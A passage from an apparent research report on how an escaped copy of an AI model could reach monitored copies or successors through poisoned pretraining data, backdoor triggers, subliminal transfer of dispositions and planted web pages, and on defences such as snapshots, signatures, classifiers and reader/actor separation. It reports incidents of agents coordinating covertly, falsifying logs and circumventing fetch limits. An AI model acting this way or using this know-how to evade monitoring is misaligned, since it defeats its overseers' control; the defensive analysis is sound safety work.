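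| Documents needed in 15 trillion tokens | 250 | About 89,000 |
| Random pages to try for 15 trillion tokens, at 0.13% each | About 190,000 | About 69 million |

Automated software could plausibly comment on 190,000 pages, whereas 69 million would be a huge campaign that website operators would probably notice.

For simple triggers, the evidence suggests that an attack takes a fixed number of documents whatever the dataset's size, within the range that researchers have tested. But the largest run by Souly and colleagues used 260 billion tokens, and a dataset of 15 trillion would be 58 times as large. In that dataset, 250 documents would be about 0.000003% of the text. As of late November 2026, nobody appears to have published a larger replication.

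The number of attempts needed may also depend on document length. Graf and colleagues combine their survival rate with the figure of 250 documents and conclude that an attacker would need to try between 100,000 and a million pages. But their comments averaged only 37.5 words, or perhaps 50 tokens. If the total amount of planted text matters more than the number of documents, matching 420,000 tokens would take about 8,400 surviving comments, or about 6.5 million attempts. The experiments with 250 documents did not vary length and number separately, so they don't show which matters more.

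General damage to a model does depend on the share. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, compared models trained on partly corrupted text with clean ones. If ε is the corrupted share and Δ the relative increase in perplexity on clean text, their results roughly follow

Δ ≈ C εᵃ,

where C and a depend on the model's size and how long it has trained. As ε approaches zero, so does the damage. A few hundred documents in trillions of tokens would therefore leave the model's general quality almost unchanged, and a developer who tests only general quality would see nothing wrong.

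### More complex behaviour

An uncontrolled copy would gain little from making a monitored copy produce gibberish. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tests an attack closer to what it might use, in which an agent runs a command chosen by an outsider. The command downloads and runs a program from the outsider's server, so the outsider can change the program long after training.

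The researchers trained three models, with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights, on 100 billion tokens from FineWeb. They then turned the models into agents using only clean data, in steps that included fine-tuning on examples, training on preferences and reinforcement learning on computer tasks. They gave each agent 32 attempts at every test prompt and counted a success if at least one attempt contained the command.

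| Planted share 0.1%, after all training | 0.6 billion weights | 1.7 billion | 4 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger is an ordinary file path | 13.1% | 51.9% | 92.7% |
| Trigger is a rare string in the material the agent reads | 2.1% | 4.0% | 10.5% |

The 92.7% figure counts the best of 32 attempts, so it overstates how likely the backdoor is to work in a single encounter. If the attempts were independent, the chance per attempt would be only about 8%. Counting the best of 32 is still reasonable for a widely used agent, which will meet the same trigger many times.

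The share of 0.1% is also large, at 100 million tokens even in this small dataset. The researchers tried smaller amounts with the 4-billion-parameter model and the rare string, with one run each. At 0.0005%, which was 2,500 documents of about 200 tokens, the agent issued the command on 1.4% of prompts. At 0.01%, twenty times as much, it did so on 0.8%, and the researchers attributed the lower rate to noise. The 2,500 documents contained about as much text as the 250 that reliably produced gibberish, so training an agent to take an action seems to require far more planted text than training a model to produce gibberish, or the action survives later training less well.

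With the file-path trigger, the attack succeeded on 92.7% of prompts when the documents stated the rule as an ordinary fact, but on only 3.2% when they imitated a conversation. A filter that looks for chat transcripts would miss the more effective documents. On general ability tests after pretraining, the poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% and the clean one 58.3%, so these tests did not reveal the poisoning.

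Larger models were more vulnerable in every comparison at 0.1%, whereas planted beliefs in Graf and colleagues' study survived less well in larger models. Zhang, Rando and colleagues saw no clear overall pattern with size. Hu and colleagues expect frontier models to be at least as vulnerable as their own but could not test this. The command was also a fixed string, and they leave open whether planted text could teach a model to adapt its actions to the situation. A general inclination to help an uncontrolled copy would be even harder to reduce to a fixed string, and evidence about such dispositions comes from a different kind of experiment.

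### A trigger taught first and shown later

The free copy could combine planted training text with planted web pages. It would first publish documents that teach a successor to react to a trigger. After the developer trained and released the successor, the free copy would put the trigger on web pages the successor might read.

The two copies would then not have to guess the same signal, because training would teach the successor to react to it. But this could only work starting with the next model that the developer trains on newly collected text, so it would not affect monitored models already in use.

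*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (Matsuoka, 2026) treats the hidden rule and the trigger as separate objects, which may come from different people at different times. The rule could be in the weights, an agent's memory or an add-on, and it may go unused for months. Removing the page with the trigger leaves the rule in place, so someone else could discover the trigger and use it.

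Both stages have to succeed, which means that enough documents must enter training, the backdoor must survive later training, the successor must read the trigger, and nothing must block the resulting action. Hu and colleagues' experiment with the rare string comes closest to this case, because the trigger sat in material accompanying the agent's task, such as a support ticket or a log. Even when 0.1% of the training data was planted, the largest agent reacted on only 10.5% of prompts in 32 attempts.

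Their other trigger, a file path containing the name of a particular company, makes the second stage unnecessary. An agent working on that company's computers would see the path during normal work, so the free copy would not need to publish anything after training. A defender could not remove every such path from the agent's input without making the agent less useful. Limits on what the agent may do would still apply, such as a rule that a person must approve any downloaded program before it runs.

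Researchers have demonstrated the separate parts of such an attack, but Matsuoka found no public case, up to 5 August 2026, of the full sequence from hidden rule to trigger to coordinated damage. His scenario covers many routes besides an uncontrolled copy. The absence of a known case is weak reassurance, since a backdoor that nobody has triggered would leave nothing to report.

### What the free copy could not check

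A free copy would have to publish its text without knowing when the developer would stop collecting data for the next model, or whether that model would be trained on new web pages at all. The developer might train it from scratch, or continue training an existing model on mostly private data. A page published a week after the cut-off would miss the next model and could reach only the one after it.

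The free copy could study the public filters of open projects and test its text against them. This makes developers who publish their data and methods easier to target than closed ones, as Graf and colleagues note. The free copy's own developer would probably be closed. The copy's weights might contain some knowledge of that developer's past methods, but it could not tell whether those methods had changed or whether a new filter screened for this kind of text.

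It would also have to guess how much to publish. Too little would have no effect, but more text would give moderators and the developer more chances to notice a pattern. The right amount depends on the survival rate, the mixing recipe and perhaps the size of the dataset, none of which it could measure from outside. Many developers now add a late stage of pretraining that gives more weight to high-quality text. Hu and colleagues did not include such a stage, and its effect on a backdoor is unknown.

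The researchers avoided most of this uncertainty. Zhang, Rando and colleagues, like Hu and colleagues, placed the planted documents directly in the training data, though they withheld some details, such as the chat format, from their imagined attackers. Graf and colleagues ran separate experiments to measure how much planted text passed the filters and how it affected models. None of these studies followed planted text from a live website into a commercial model.

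The free copy could learn more after the successor's release. If the public can use the model, the free copy could open an account, enter the trigger and watch the response. It would learn little from a failed test, because the text might never have entered training, or later training might have removed the effect. Testing would also leave the trigger, an odd phrase, in the developer's logs, and the developer could then search its training data for that phrase.

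## Whether planted data can pass on a disposition

A disposition is a general tendency, such as honesty or a liking for cats. If an uncontrolled copy could pass its own dispositions to a successor, it would not need a backdoor's trigger, because the successor would already be inclined to help. But a disposition shows in ordinary behaviour, so the developer could notice it in almost any test or conversation.

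Published text might pass on a disposition in two ways. The successor might learn how an AI is supposed to behave by reading descriptions of AI systems. Or it might pick up one of the free copy's tendencies from text the free copy wrote about an unrelated subject.

### Text about how AI systems behave

Pretraining data contains a lot of writing about AI, including science fiction and research papers on how a model might deceive its developer. Later in training, the model learns to answer as an AI assistant. The hypothesis of self-fulfilling misalignment is that the model bases this role partly on what it has read about AI, so reading predictions that AI will be treacherous makes it more likely to become treacherous.

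Critics of the hypothesis objected in 2025 that a model can learn the same behaviour from stories about people. In one analysis of a model's statement that it preferred to keep running, the most influential training text was a script featuring HAL 9000, the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, but the second was about a man dying of thirst who comes face to face with a snake. Removing the stories about AI would not have removed the idea of self-preservation from the training data. Others objected that a sufficiently capable model would work out for itself when deception is useful. Supporters replied that the hypothesis is about what a model is inclined to do, since a model can know what deception is without expecting an AI like itself to deceive.

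Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested the hypothesis by pretraining four models from scratch. Each had 6.9 billion weights and was trained on 500 billion tokens of web text, then on 50 billion tokens of longer or higher-quality text in a late stage called midtraining. One model was trained on this data unchanged. For another, a blocklist removed most text about AI. The remaining two were also trained on synthetic documents in which an AI faces a high-stakes choice. These documents made up about 1% of each stage (5 billion tokens, then 500 million). The AI takes the harmful option in one model's documents and the safe option in the other's.

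The researchers then gave the models 4,174 questions, each describing a situation and offering two actions. One action was misaligned but would help an AI, for example, to avoid shutdown or gain resources. The synthetic documents covered the situations in 2,671 of the questions. The researchers wrote no documents for the other 1,503, so that they could test whether any effect would spread to them. The table shows how often the models chose the misaligned action before any post-training (the fine-tuning that turns a pretrained model into an assistant).

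| Pretraining data | Situations the documents covered | Other situations |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about misaligned AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about aligned AI added | 9% | 6% |

Text about AI clearly changed the models' answers, but much more in the safe direction than in the harmful one. The documents about misaligned AI raised the rate of harmful choices by 6 percentage points, to 51%, and only in the situations they covered. Picking at random would give 50%, so the model had no overall preference for the harmful action. The documents about aligned AI had a large effect that spread to situations they didn't cover.

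Post-training then changed how the models ranked. Tice and colleagues fine-tuned all four models on the same 2.15 million example conversations and 270,000 pairs of better and worse answers. When they also instructed the models to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model that had read about aligned AI chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary data. But the model that had read about misaligned AI now also chose it less often than the ordinary model did. One possible reason is that models that have seen a bad behaviour often represent it more distinctly, which makes it easier for later training to suppress.

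That is good news for a defender, with some reservations. Adding the same kind of documents only late in training had a larger effect on the pretrained models, and some of these late additions left a lasting increase in misalignment. The researchers trained one model per condition, so they could not measure how much the results vary by chance. Their post-training was also simpler than a frontier developer's and left out reinforcement learning.

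Choosing between two written options is also very different from acting as an agent. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) describes earlier research at Anthropic in which standard safety training made a model behave well in chat, but its misaligned behaviour persisted in agentic tasks. A disposition could therefore look weaker in a questionnaire than it is in agentic tasks.

A free copy could write about its own model by name instead of about AI in general. Forethought's *Stickiness in AI Behavioral Design* suggests that descriptions of "Claude" or "ChatGPT" could influence a successor more than descriptions of AI in general, although post-training might remove much of this effect too. None of these studies tested this. The free copy's text would also compete with the large amount of text that people already publish about named models. For example, news reports on the July attack on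 Hugging Face already describe misbehaviour by OpenAI's models, and a successor could read them.

### Tendencies in unrelated text

In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported an effect they named subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. The researchers tell a model, the teacher, that it loves cats, and ask it to continue lists of random numbers. They discard any answer containing anything but numbers. Then they fine-tune a second model, the student, on the remaining lists, without the instruction about cats. The student now often answers "cat" when asked for its favourite animal.

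Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models and less consistently in open-weight ones. It appeared when teacher and student started from the same base model, but not when a GPT-4.1 teacher wrote the training data for a student based on Alibaba's Qwen. A free copy and the monitored copies share a base model, so they meet this condition. The free copy could pass on a tendency without deliberately hiding anything in the text, even when writing about an unrelated subject such as gardening.

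The original paper also offered a mathematical explanation, and a simplified version shows why the subject of the text might not matter. Let θ₀ be the weights that teacher and student both start from, and let the teacher's weights be θ₀ + d, where d is the small change that gave it the trait. On any given input, the teacher's output then differs from the student's by about J d, where J is the matrix of derivatives of the output with respect to the weights. If training reduces half the squared difference between the two outputs, its first small step changes the student's weights by η JᵀJ d, where η is the step size. The overlap between this step and the teacher's own change is

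d · (η JᵀJ d) = η |J d|² ≥ 0.

The student's first step therefore never points away from the teacher's change, whatever the input is about. A student that starts from other weights has a different J, so the guarantee no longer holds. The argument covers only one small step towards the teacher's full output and doesn't establish how large the effect will be.

In the cat experiment, the teacher's weights don't change, since the preference comes from an instruction. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) proposes that such an instruction acts much like a fixed push on the model's internal activations, and that the student learns to reproduce the push. Consistent with this, the researchers could not make a model prefer certain animals, such as raccoons and giraffes, by pushing its activations directly, and preferences for those animals did not transfer through training either.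 A free copy whose weights are unchanged but which has been made hostile by its context would resemble this teacher, while one that a thief has fine-tuned would be closer to the teacher in the equation.

### The dispute over the cause

Nief and colleagues argued in June 2026 that subliminal learning is a by-product of a particular fine-tuning method. The method, LoRA, leaves the original weights W₀ alone and trains two much smaller matrices, B and A, whose product it adds to them:

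W = W₀ + (α/r) BA.

The rank r limits how many independent directions the change can have, and α sets its size. For a 4,000-by-4,000 matrix, a rank of 8 means training 64,000 numbers instead of 16 million.

With 10,000 number lists per teacher, Nief and colleagues found that transfer rose and then fell as the LoRA rank increased. A preference for cats transferred best at rank 8 and one for eagles at rank 64. The effect disappeared when they trained all the weights (full fine-tuning). Developers train all the weights in pretraining, so if the effect depends on LoRA, a free copy could not use it to pass a disposition to a successor through pretraining data.

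The effect also depended on context. One Qwen student learned its teacher's preference for wolves under Qwen's standard opening instruction, which states the model's name and maker. It named the wolf in 50% of its answers under that same instruction, 20% when the instruction called it ChatGPT instead, and 13% with no instruction.

In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (November 2026), Feng, Springer and colleagues disputed the explanation. Nief and colleagues had used the same learning rate (the size of each training step) for every rank, although low ranks need much larger steps. When Feng and colleagues tuned the learning rate for each rank, the lowest ranks transferred the preference best and the rise-and-fall pattern disappeared. After training on 25,800 lists from a teacher that loved cats, a rank-1 student named the cat 87% of the time, while a fully fine-tuned student did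 so 3% of the time. With 500,000 lists, full fine-tuning also transferred the preference strongly.

The students needed many different lists. Higher-rank students that went through the same 10,000 lists 40 times stayed below the level that two passes through 25,800 lists produced. Feng and colleagues suggest that a student can memorise a small set of lists one by one, but that with a very large set it is simpler to learn whatever produced them, including the preference.

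Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, also saw transfer when they trained all the weights of a small model. The effect therefore doesn't appear to be an artefact of LoRA, but Nief and colleagues' finding about context still stands. Feng and colleagues tested their students under the same standard instruction used in training, so their results don't show whether the preference would survive a change of context.

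### How much a shared base matters

Tang and colleagues also showed that a shared base model helps greatly but isn't necessary. They used versions of Pythia, an open model with 160 million weights, that differed in their random starting weights, the order of their pretraining data, or both. Control students learned from number lists written by a teacher with no added preference. The table shows how many students were more likely than every control student to name the teacher's animal, and the median gain among those students.

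| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median gain among them |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Both different | 19% | 0.8 points |

The values in the last three rows are too high to be chance, but the effects are small. The strongest transfer between different Pythia models often came after training on numbers for so long that the students' general language ability declined, which no developer would accept. Transfer also occurred between Pythia and OLMo, an open model with a different architecture. Among the 14% of students that beat every control, the median gain was 2.5 points.

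Same-model pairs had no consistent advantage when the student learned from the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token instead of from finished text. A developer can train this way with its own models, but a free copy that publishes web pages provides only finished text, so the weaker results in the table apply to it.

### Which tendencies transfer

The student doesn't always acquire the tendency that the teacher had. Zhao and Zhong (2026), in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, gave teachers a favourite colour, animal, city or other item and measured how the student's liking for every item in the same category changed. If z is the teacher's favourite and z′ a possible answer, the measure is the average over several questions q of

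log [p_after(z′ | q) / p_before(z′ | q)].

A value of 0.69 means the answer became about twice as likely. For example, a teacher that loved emerald could raise the student's probability of answering "green" by a larger factor than its probability of answering "emerald".

In 678 of 900 cases, some other item gained more than the teacher's favourite. In 508 of those, an item from the same group did, such as a similar colour or an animal from the same family. Teacher and student always started from identical weights, so differences between the models did not cause the mismatch. If an uncontrolled copy planted data to pass on one exact tendency, the data would often pass on a related one more strongly.

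Most of this research concerns favourite animals and colours, which are much simpler than a willingness to deceive. Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) tested more complex traits in *Beyond Owls*. They fine-tuned a teacher to count letters in a text, then trained a student on 11,000 of its answers to unrelated questions. The student's accuracy rose from 27% to 60%, compared with 95% for the teacher. The same procedure did not improve the accuracy of a student from a different model family.

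The researchers also tested a conditional habit. The teacher answered in French if the prompt contained a woman's name, and otherwise in English. Students then trained on number lists that contained no names or French. When they learned from the teacher's probabilities on 90,000 lists, they answered in French to 23.5% of prompts with a woman's name and to none of the others. A student that saw only finished lists needed 4.5 million of them, and its rate of French answers to prompts with a woman's name peaked at 17.0% and fell to 8.5% by the end of training.

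In a third test, the teacher cheated at a chess game that it could not win honestly. Students that learned from its probabilities on 100,000 number lists tried to cheat in 58% of games, compared with 11% for the original model. This result is the closest to the misbehaviour a developer would worry about, but it did not come from finished text. Predicting the output of a small random neural network, a skill that the student entirely lacked, transferred only through probabilities. Dubiński and colleagues describe their results as proof that such transfer can happen and don't claim that it matters in practice.

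### How much text a free copy would need

Tice and colleagues used about 7.4 million documents on misaligned AI, roughly 30,000 times the 250 that were enough to create a simple backdoor. Making up 1% of a 15-trillion-token dataset would take 150 billion tokens, or about 200 million documents of the same length. No uncontrolled copy could publish that much without attracting attention.

A free copy might need fewer documents if it wanted to influence only one situation, such as whether the monitored copy reports a message from another copy. Tice and colleagues wrote about 2,800 documents for each situation, and the harmful documents affected only the situations they described, so thousands of documents might have some effect on a single situation. But the average effect at that number was small, and the experiment didn't vary the number of documents per situation. Tice and colleagues also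 leave open whether a fixed number of documents would be enough in a larger dataset.

Planted data may fail to pass on a disposition because, unlike a rare trigger, a disposition concerns situations that other people also write about. Every ordinary document about a loyal or honest assistant counteracts the planted ones. The developer can also add such documents, and in Tice and colleagues' experiment they were far more effective than the harmful kind.

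Dilution is a more serious problem for subliminal learning. In the number-list experiments, the student trained only on the teacher's output. The 500,000 lists that were enough for full fine-tuning contain perhaps 25 million tokens, assuming about 50 per list. That would be less than 0.0002% of a 15-trillion-token dataset, and none of these studies tested a mixture nearly that dilute.

Customers of a popular model publish much of what it writes, so the web already contains a great deal of text by monitored copies with the same weights as the free copy. In the dataset, any traces of the free copy's hostility would have to compete with traces of the monitored copies' ordinary behaviour. Rewriting the text might not remove those traces. In *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026), student models still picked up the trait from paraphrased data in many configurations,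 though the strength of the effect varied between models and traits.

### Whether the successor has the same base

The usual ways of making a successor model make it hard for a free copy to pass on a disposition. If the developer fine-tunes the existing base model again, the successor shares the free copy's base, but the free copy can add little to the fine-tuning data. If the developer pretrains a new model, the free copy's web pages can enter the data, but the new model starts from new random weights and often has a different architecture. The transfer would then be weak, like the transfer Tang and colleagues measured between unrelated models.

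Both conditions hold if the developer continues to pretrain the old base model on newly collected web text. Tang and colleagues tested successive versions from a single Pythia training run and found that transfer between two late versions was generally strong, which suggests that a model updated this way would remain susceptible. Defenders worried about subliminal learning should therefore watch this kind of update most closely.

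The developer's own training data is more likely than web pages to pass on a disposition. Forethought points out that companies routinely train new models on answers and reasoning text from their current ones, and that this can pass on tendencies even after the text is filtered. If the monitored model has the same hostile tendency as the free copy, the developer may already be passing it on through far more data than the free copy could plant, often to a model with the same base. The free copy's pages would add little, and could make a difference only if the free copy had acquired a tendency that the monitored copies lack.

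### A preference and a plan

Even a successful transfer would give the successor little of the information it needs to coordinate with the uncontrolled copy. A favourite animal is one word, while a coordinated plan includes facts, such as that an uncontrolled copy exists, where it publishes and what the successor should do. No one has shown that number lists from a teacher model that prefers cats can carry such facts. Documents about AI could state them openly, but then the developer could find them by searching its training data.

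However, a message only works if its reader is willing to act on it, and a planted disposition could make the monitored copy willing. Forethought expects that developers can correct narrow, easily noticed behaviours with training data that counters them, but thinks abstract attitudes and goals could be much harder to change. The French-speaking students also show that a transferred tendency can stay hidden in most conversations, so ordinary tests might not reveal every one.

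Instances with similar dispositions might not need a plan in advance. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face worked one out as they went, but they needed their message board to do it. A successor that had picked up a free copy's attitudes from training data would still have to read something from the free copy, or from other instances like itself, before it could act together with them.

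## Filtering what a deployed model reads

An uncontrolled copy can influence a deployed model only through text that the model reads, so a defender can try to control that text. Some measures limit which sources the text may come from, whatever it contains. Others accept text from many sources and inspect it for something wrong. Restricting sources fails when the uncontrolled copy can write to a permitted source, and inspection fails when planted text looks like any other text.

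### Restricting sources

The simplest restriction is a list of domains that the operator allows its agents to open. A gateway, which is a separate program between the agent and the network, checks the address of every request and refuses any whose domain isn't on the list. It has to repeat the check whenever a site redirects the request, because an allowed site may forward visitors to one that isn't listed.

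Such a list limits which sites the monitored copy can read, but not who can write to them. If it includes a wiki, a code-hosting service or a news site with comments, anyone with an account there, including the free copy, can post text that the monitored copy may read. Agents can also use a permitted destination in ways the operator doesn't expect. In the July evaluation, OpenAI's agents had access to an internal package server for their work and used it as a message board. Willison thinks the restriction on the agents that used the German wiki failed because OpenAI assumed that a request to fetch a page can't change anything on a site. In some old wiki software, it can.

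The marketing firm Stan Ventures reports that OpenAI considered limiting AI agents to well-known sites but saw two problems. Those sites can redirect an agent elsewhere, and users who see too many warnings start to ignore them. OpenAI's agents instead load an address automatically only if it has already appeared on the public web. This protects the user's data, because an address created to send a private detail to an outsider won't normally have appeared before. It does little against planted data, since a planted page can also be public.

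A frozen snapshot is a stored copy of web pages or files, fixed at a known date, that the model reads instead of the live source. The operator crawls the chosen sites once, records the date and a hash of each page, builds a search index over the copy, and cuts the model's connection to the live web. The model's searches then return only stored pages.

If the operator finished the snapshot before the uncontrolled copy began to run, the snapshot can't contain anything that copy wrote. Inspection can't guarantee this, because it relies on someone recognising the copy's messages.

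The operator therefore needs to know when the free copy began to run, or at least a date before which it can't have existed. The developer knows one such date, the day it started to train the model. If it began training from scratch on 1 March, no copy of that model existed in February, so a February snapshot is safe from such copies even if nobody has noticed the escape. A developer that also worries about free copies of earlier models, which could write text meant for their successors, needs an older snapshot. The drawback is that the snapshot is older than the model that reads it.

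A rolling snapshot is a compromise that adds new pages only after a fixed delay, such as 30 days. This keeps the free copy's pages out for its first 30 days, so it helps only if the developer learns of the free copy in that time and stops the updates. OpenAI's staff appear to have found the posts on the German wiki after four weeks, so a 30-day delay would barely have been enough. A free copy that was trying to hide might take much longer to find.

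The guarantee also depends on the snapshot being frozen. The date has to come from the operator's own crawler, since anyone can put a false date on a page, and the software must not fetch missing pages from the live web. A cache that passes requests on to live sites is therefore not a frozen snapshot. For example, the timeline in OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face incident records that agents used a service called WebCache to write a file to Hugging Face on 26 May.

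An operator can use digital signatures to filter text by its publisher instead of its address. Each publisher has a secret key and a matching public key. The publisher's software computes a hash of a package or document and combines it with the secret key to produce a signature. The operator's software uses the public key to check the signature against the file, and the check fails if anyone has changed a single character. The operator keeps a list of publishers whose keys it accepts, and its software refuses any file without a valid signature from one of them.

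A valid signature shows which key holder signed the file and that nobody has altered it since, but not that the contents are harmless. A free copy could create its own keys, so the protection comes mainly from the list of accepted publishers. Even a trusted publisher may sign a package that includes a stranger's contribution. Retrieval software has to check the signature before it splits a document into chunks, because the signature covers only the whole file. It should then store the publisher's name with each chunk.

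### Inspecting content

A classifier in this setting is usually a small model that reads a text before the main model does and scores how likely the text is to be an attack. Software blocks the text if the score exceeds a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more planted text but also blocks more harmless text.

Zhang and colleagues also recommend simpler checks. Software can count invisible characters, detect a sudden change to a popular document, or flag a tool result that has a sentence in a field meant for yes or no. These checks need to cover more than the body of a page. OpenAI reports that during training, some of its agents left messages for one another in web addresses listed on a shared page.

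Rewriting replaces the text instead of scoring it. A second model reads the page and restates the parts that matter for the task, and the monitored model sees only this restatement. This removes the layout, the exact wording and most odd strings of characters. The second model should have different weights, because another instance of the monitored model might be manipulated by the same text or preserve a message on purpose.

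Neither method can show that nothing gets through. Suppose a filter would accept any of N versions of a page. An author who chooses among them can convey up to log₂ N bits of information, so 1,000 acceptable versions allow about 10 bits. If a rewriting model turns those 1,000 versions into only eight different restatements, 3 bits remain. In general, if M is the message, Y the original page and Z the restatement, then

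I(M; Z) ≤ I(M; Y),

where I is the number of bits that one quantity reveals about another. Rewriting a page can reduce the information about the message but can't add any. The only way to be certain that none remains is to produce the same restatement whatever the page contains, and then there is no point in reading the page.

A few bits would be of little use to an uncontrolled copy, though. Ten bits can pick out one of about 1,000 meanings only if both copies have the same list of meanings, and they have had no chance to agree on one. Without a shared list, the uncontrolled copy has to spell out what it means, which takes more text and gives a filter more to detect.

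### Separating the reader from the actor

An agent that reads web pages and has access to email can act on anything it reads. An operator can divide these jobs between two components, an actor and a reader. The actor receives the user's request and has the tools, but never sees outside text. The reader opens pages but has no other tools and no memory. When the actor needs a fact, it sends the reader a form to fill in. Ordinary software then checks that each field contains the right kind of value, such as a number for the price of a part, before returning the form to the actor.

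An instruction in the page might mislead the reader, but it can't pass through a field that accepts only a number, though the number can still be false. Less restrictive fields give less protection. A field with four permitted answers carries at most 2 bits, while a 200-word summary, which many jobs need, could contain a whole instruction or message.

The separation also limits a reader that wants to help the free copy. The reader would learn whatever the page contained, but it could pass on only what the form allows, and it would keep nothing after the session. But the information it passes on could add up over many pages. A thousand forms, each with one field that has four options, could carry up to 2,000 bits if the actor saw them all.

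Operators can also check an agent's actions before it takes them. OpenAI's coding product, Codex, has a mode in which another model reviews any action that needs special permission. When OpenAI ran this reviewer on records from the Hugging Face incident, the reviewer flagged most of the dangerous actions in each record. OpenAI calls the experiments preliminary, and they tested the reviewer on behaviour the company already knew about. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) also lists a separate check before the company's always-on agents, called dots, act.

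### Logs of everything read

A log of what a model reads lets a defender use information discovered later, although it doesn't block any text at the time. Suppose nobody recognises a message from the free copy when a model reads it, but a month later someone discovers the free copy's website. The developer can then search its logs for the site's pages and list every instance that opened one.

Searching the log works best if it contains the text itself, because a search by hash misses a page that differs by a single word. Zhang and colleagues also recommend monitoring the content of retrieved documents. Storage is a small problem, since a million pages with 10 kilobytes of text each take up only 10 gigabytes. Privacy is a bigger one, because the log would also contain customers' mail and documents.

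The agent must also be unable to alter the log. OpenAI's July agents tried to falsify records of their own actions, but OpenAI reports that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors saw.

### What each measure stops

The table compares the measures against planted data from a free copy. The ratings are judgements based on how each measure works.

| Measure | Message | Prompt injection | Trigger |
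|---|---|---|---|
| List of allowed sites | Keeps it out unless strangers can write to an allowed site | Same as for a message | Same, but ordinary text may contain the trigger anyway |
| Frozen snapshot from before the free copy existed | Excludes it by construction | Excludes the free copy's injections, but not older ones by other people | Excludes the free copy's pages, but ordinary text may contain the trigger |
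| Signatures from accepted publishers | Keep it out unless a publisher signs a stranger's text | Same as for a message | Same, but ordinary text may contain the trigger anyway |
| Classifier | Weak, because the text may contain no instruction | Good against familiar attacks, weaker against new ones | Weak unless the trigger looks odd or the defender knows it |
| Rewriting by a different model | Drops facts the task doesn't need but may keep others | Removes many, but some may trick the rewriting model | Removes most rare strings but may keep ordinary phrases |
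| Separate reader and actor | The reader learns it but can do little with it | Strong if the reader returns only fixed fields | Strong if the trigger never reaches the actor |
| Log of everything read | Blocks nothing, but allows a later search | Same as for a message | Same, once the defender knows the trigger |

Training a model to ignore instructions in outside text isn't a filter, so the table omits it. This training protects a model that could be tricked, but a model willing to follow such instructions has to be restricted by limits that don't depend on its cooperation.

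The operator's instructions may still make a model less willing to misbehave. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI found that Codex's standard instructions and software could cut a model's tendency to break into outside systems to less than 1% of its previous level. These experiments looked at hacking during a test, so they don't show whether such instructions would also make a model less willing to help a copy of itself.

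A willing model might also try to get around a filter, as models have done to complete ordinary tasks. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which Claude used URL-shortening services to avoid limits in its page-fetching tool, or worked around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee. Anthropic found minimal real-world impact, and nothing suggests that Claude was looking for messages. But these cases are a good reason to enforce source restrictions in the network, where the model can't change them, as well as in the page-fetching tool.

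### Tests against attackers who adapt

Many tests of injection defences use a fixed list of attacks. A real attacker can see what fails and try something else, so tests are more informative if they are adaptive, meaning that software or people revise the attack in response to the defence. Most of the defences in adaptive tests from 2025 and 2026 did badly.

*The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), by Nasr and colleagues, tested two defences that change only the model's prompt. One marks trusted text with special delimiters, and the other repeats the user's request after the outside text. An automated attack succeeded more than 95% of the time against both. Human testers found 265 successful attacks on the first and 178 on the second. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) reports an attack success rate of over 90% for the twelve defences Nasr and colleagues tested, and over 50% for eight defences in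 a separate study by Zhan and colleagues.

The difference between fixed and adaptive attacks was smaller in *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026). On a small Qwen model, the highest success rate, averaged across defences, rose from 21.7% with fixed attacks to 41.8% with adaptive ones. On a Llama model, the gap was 11.5 percentage points. Some defences that did best against fixed attacks let through up to 50% of adaptive ones. Part of the increase may come from the choice of cases, because the researchers used 420 cases for the fixed attacks and only 40, from a vulnerable subset, for the adaptive ones.

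*PromptArmor* (2025), which shares its name with the security company, reported a better result with a filter whose error rates stayed low even after an automated tool revised the attacks against it. But the researchers tried only one such tool and kept its five best attack templates.

The clearest success came from checking what the model writes. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine set-ups with more than 20,000 attacks that tried to extract secrets from a model. Every set-up that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. The one that held used ordinary software to check each answer before the user saw it, and no secret got through in 15,000 attacks. This supports using fixed checks outside the model. But a program can look for an operator's secrets because the operator knows what they are, and the operator doesn't know how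 a message from an uncontrolled copy would be worded.

*Beyond Pattern Matching* attributes such failures to attackers who can examine the model's internals or find out where a defence draws the line between safe and unsafe text. A free copy can examine the internals because it has the monitored model's weights. But it doesn't know where the filter draws the line if the filter is a different model that the developer keeps private. To find out, it would have to use the developer's own products, where its attempts would leave records.

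The paper argues that defences hold up better when they use something an attacker can't easily change, such as a text's provenance or whether different models disagree about it. Comparing models suits this problem because a text that the free copy has tested on itself might work on the monitored model but not on an unrelated one. The developer can also predict a suspicious page's effect by running its own copy of the model with and without the page and comparing how the copy behaves.

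Like the published injection rates, these results give no detection rate for messages, which a filter trained to find instructions might miss completely.

### One planted page among a million

Even a classifier with a high detection rate produces mostly false alarms when planted pages are rare. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the monitored instances read a million pages and one of them contains planted data. The classifier detects 90% of planted pages and raises a false alarm on 0.1% of harmless ones. The expected results are

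- 999,999 × 0.001 ≈ 1,000 false alarms
- 1 × 0.9 = 0.9 true finds.

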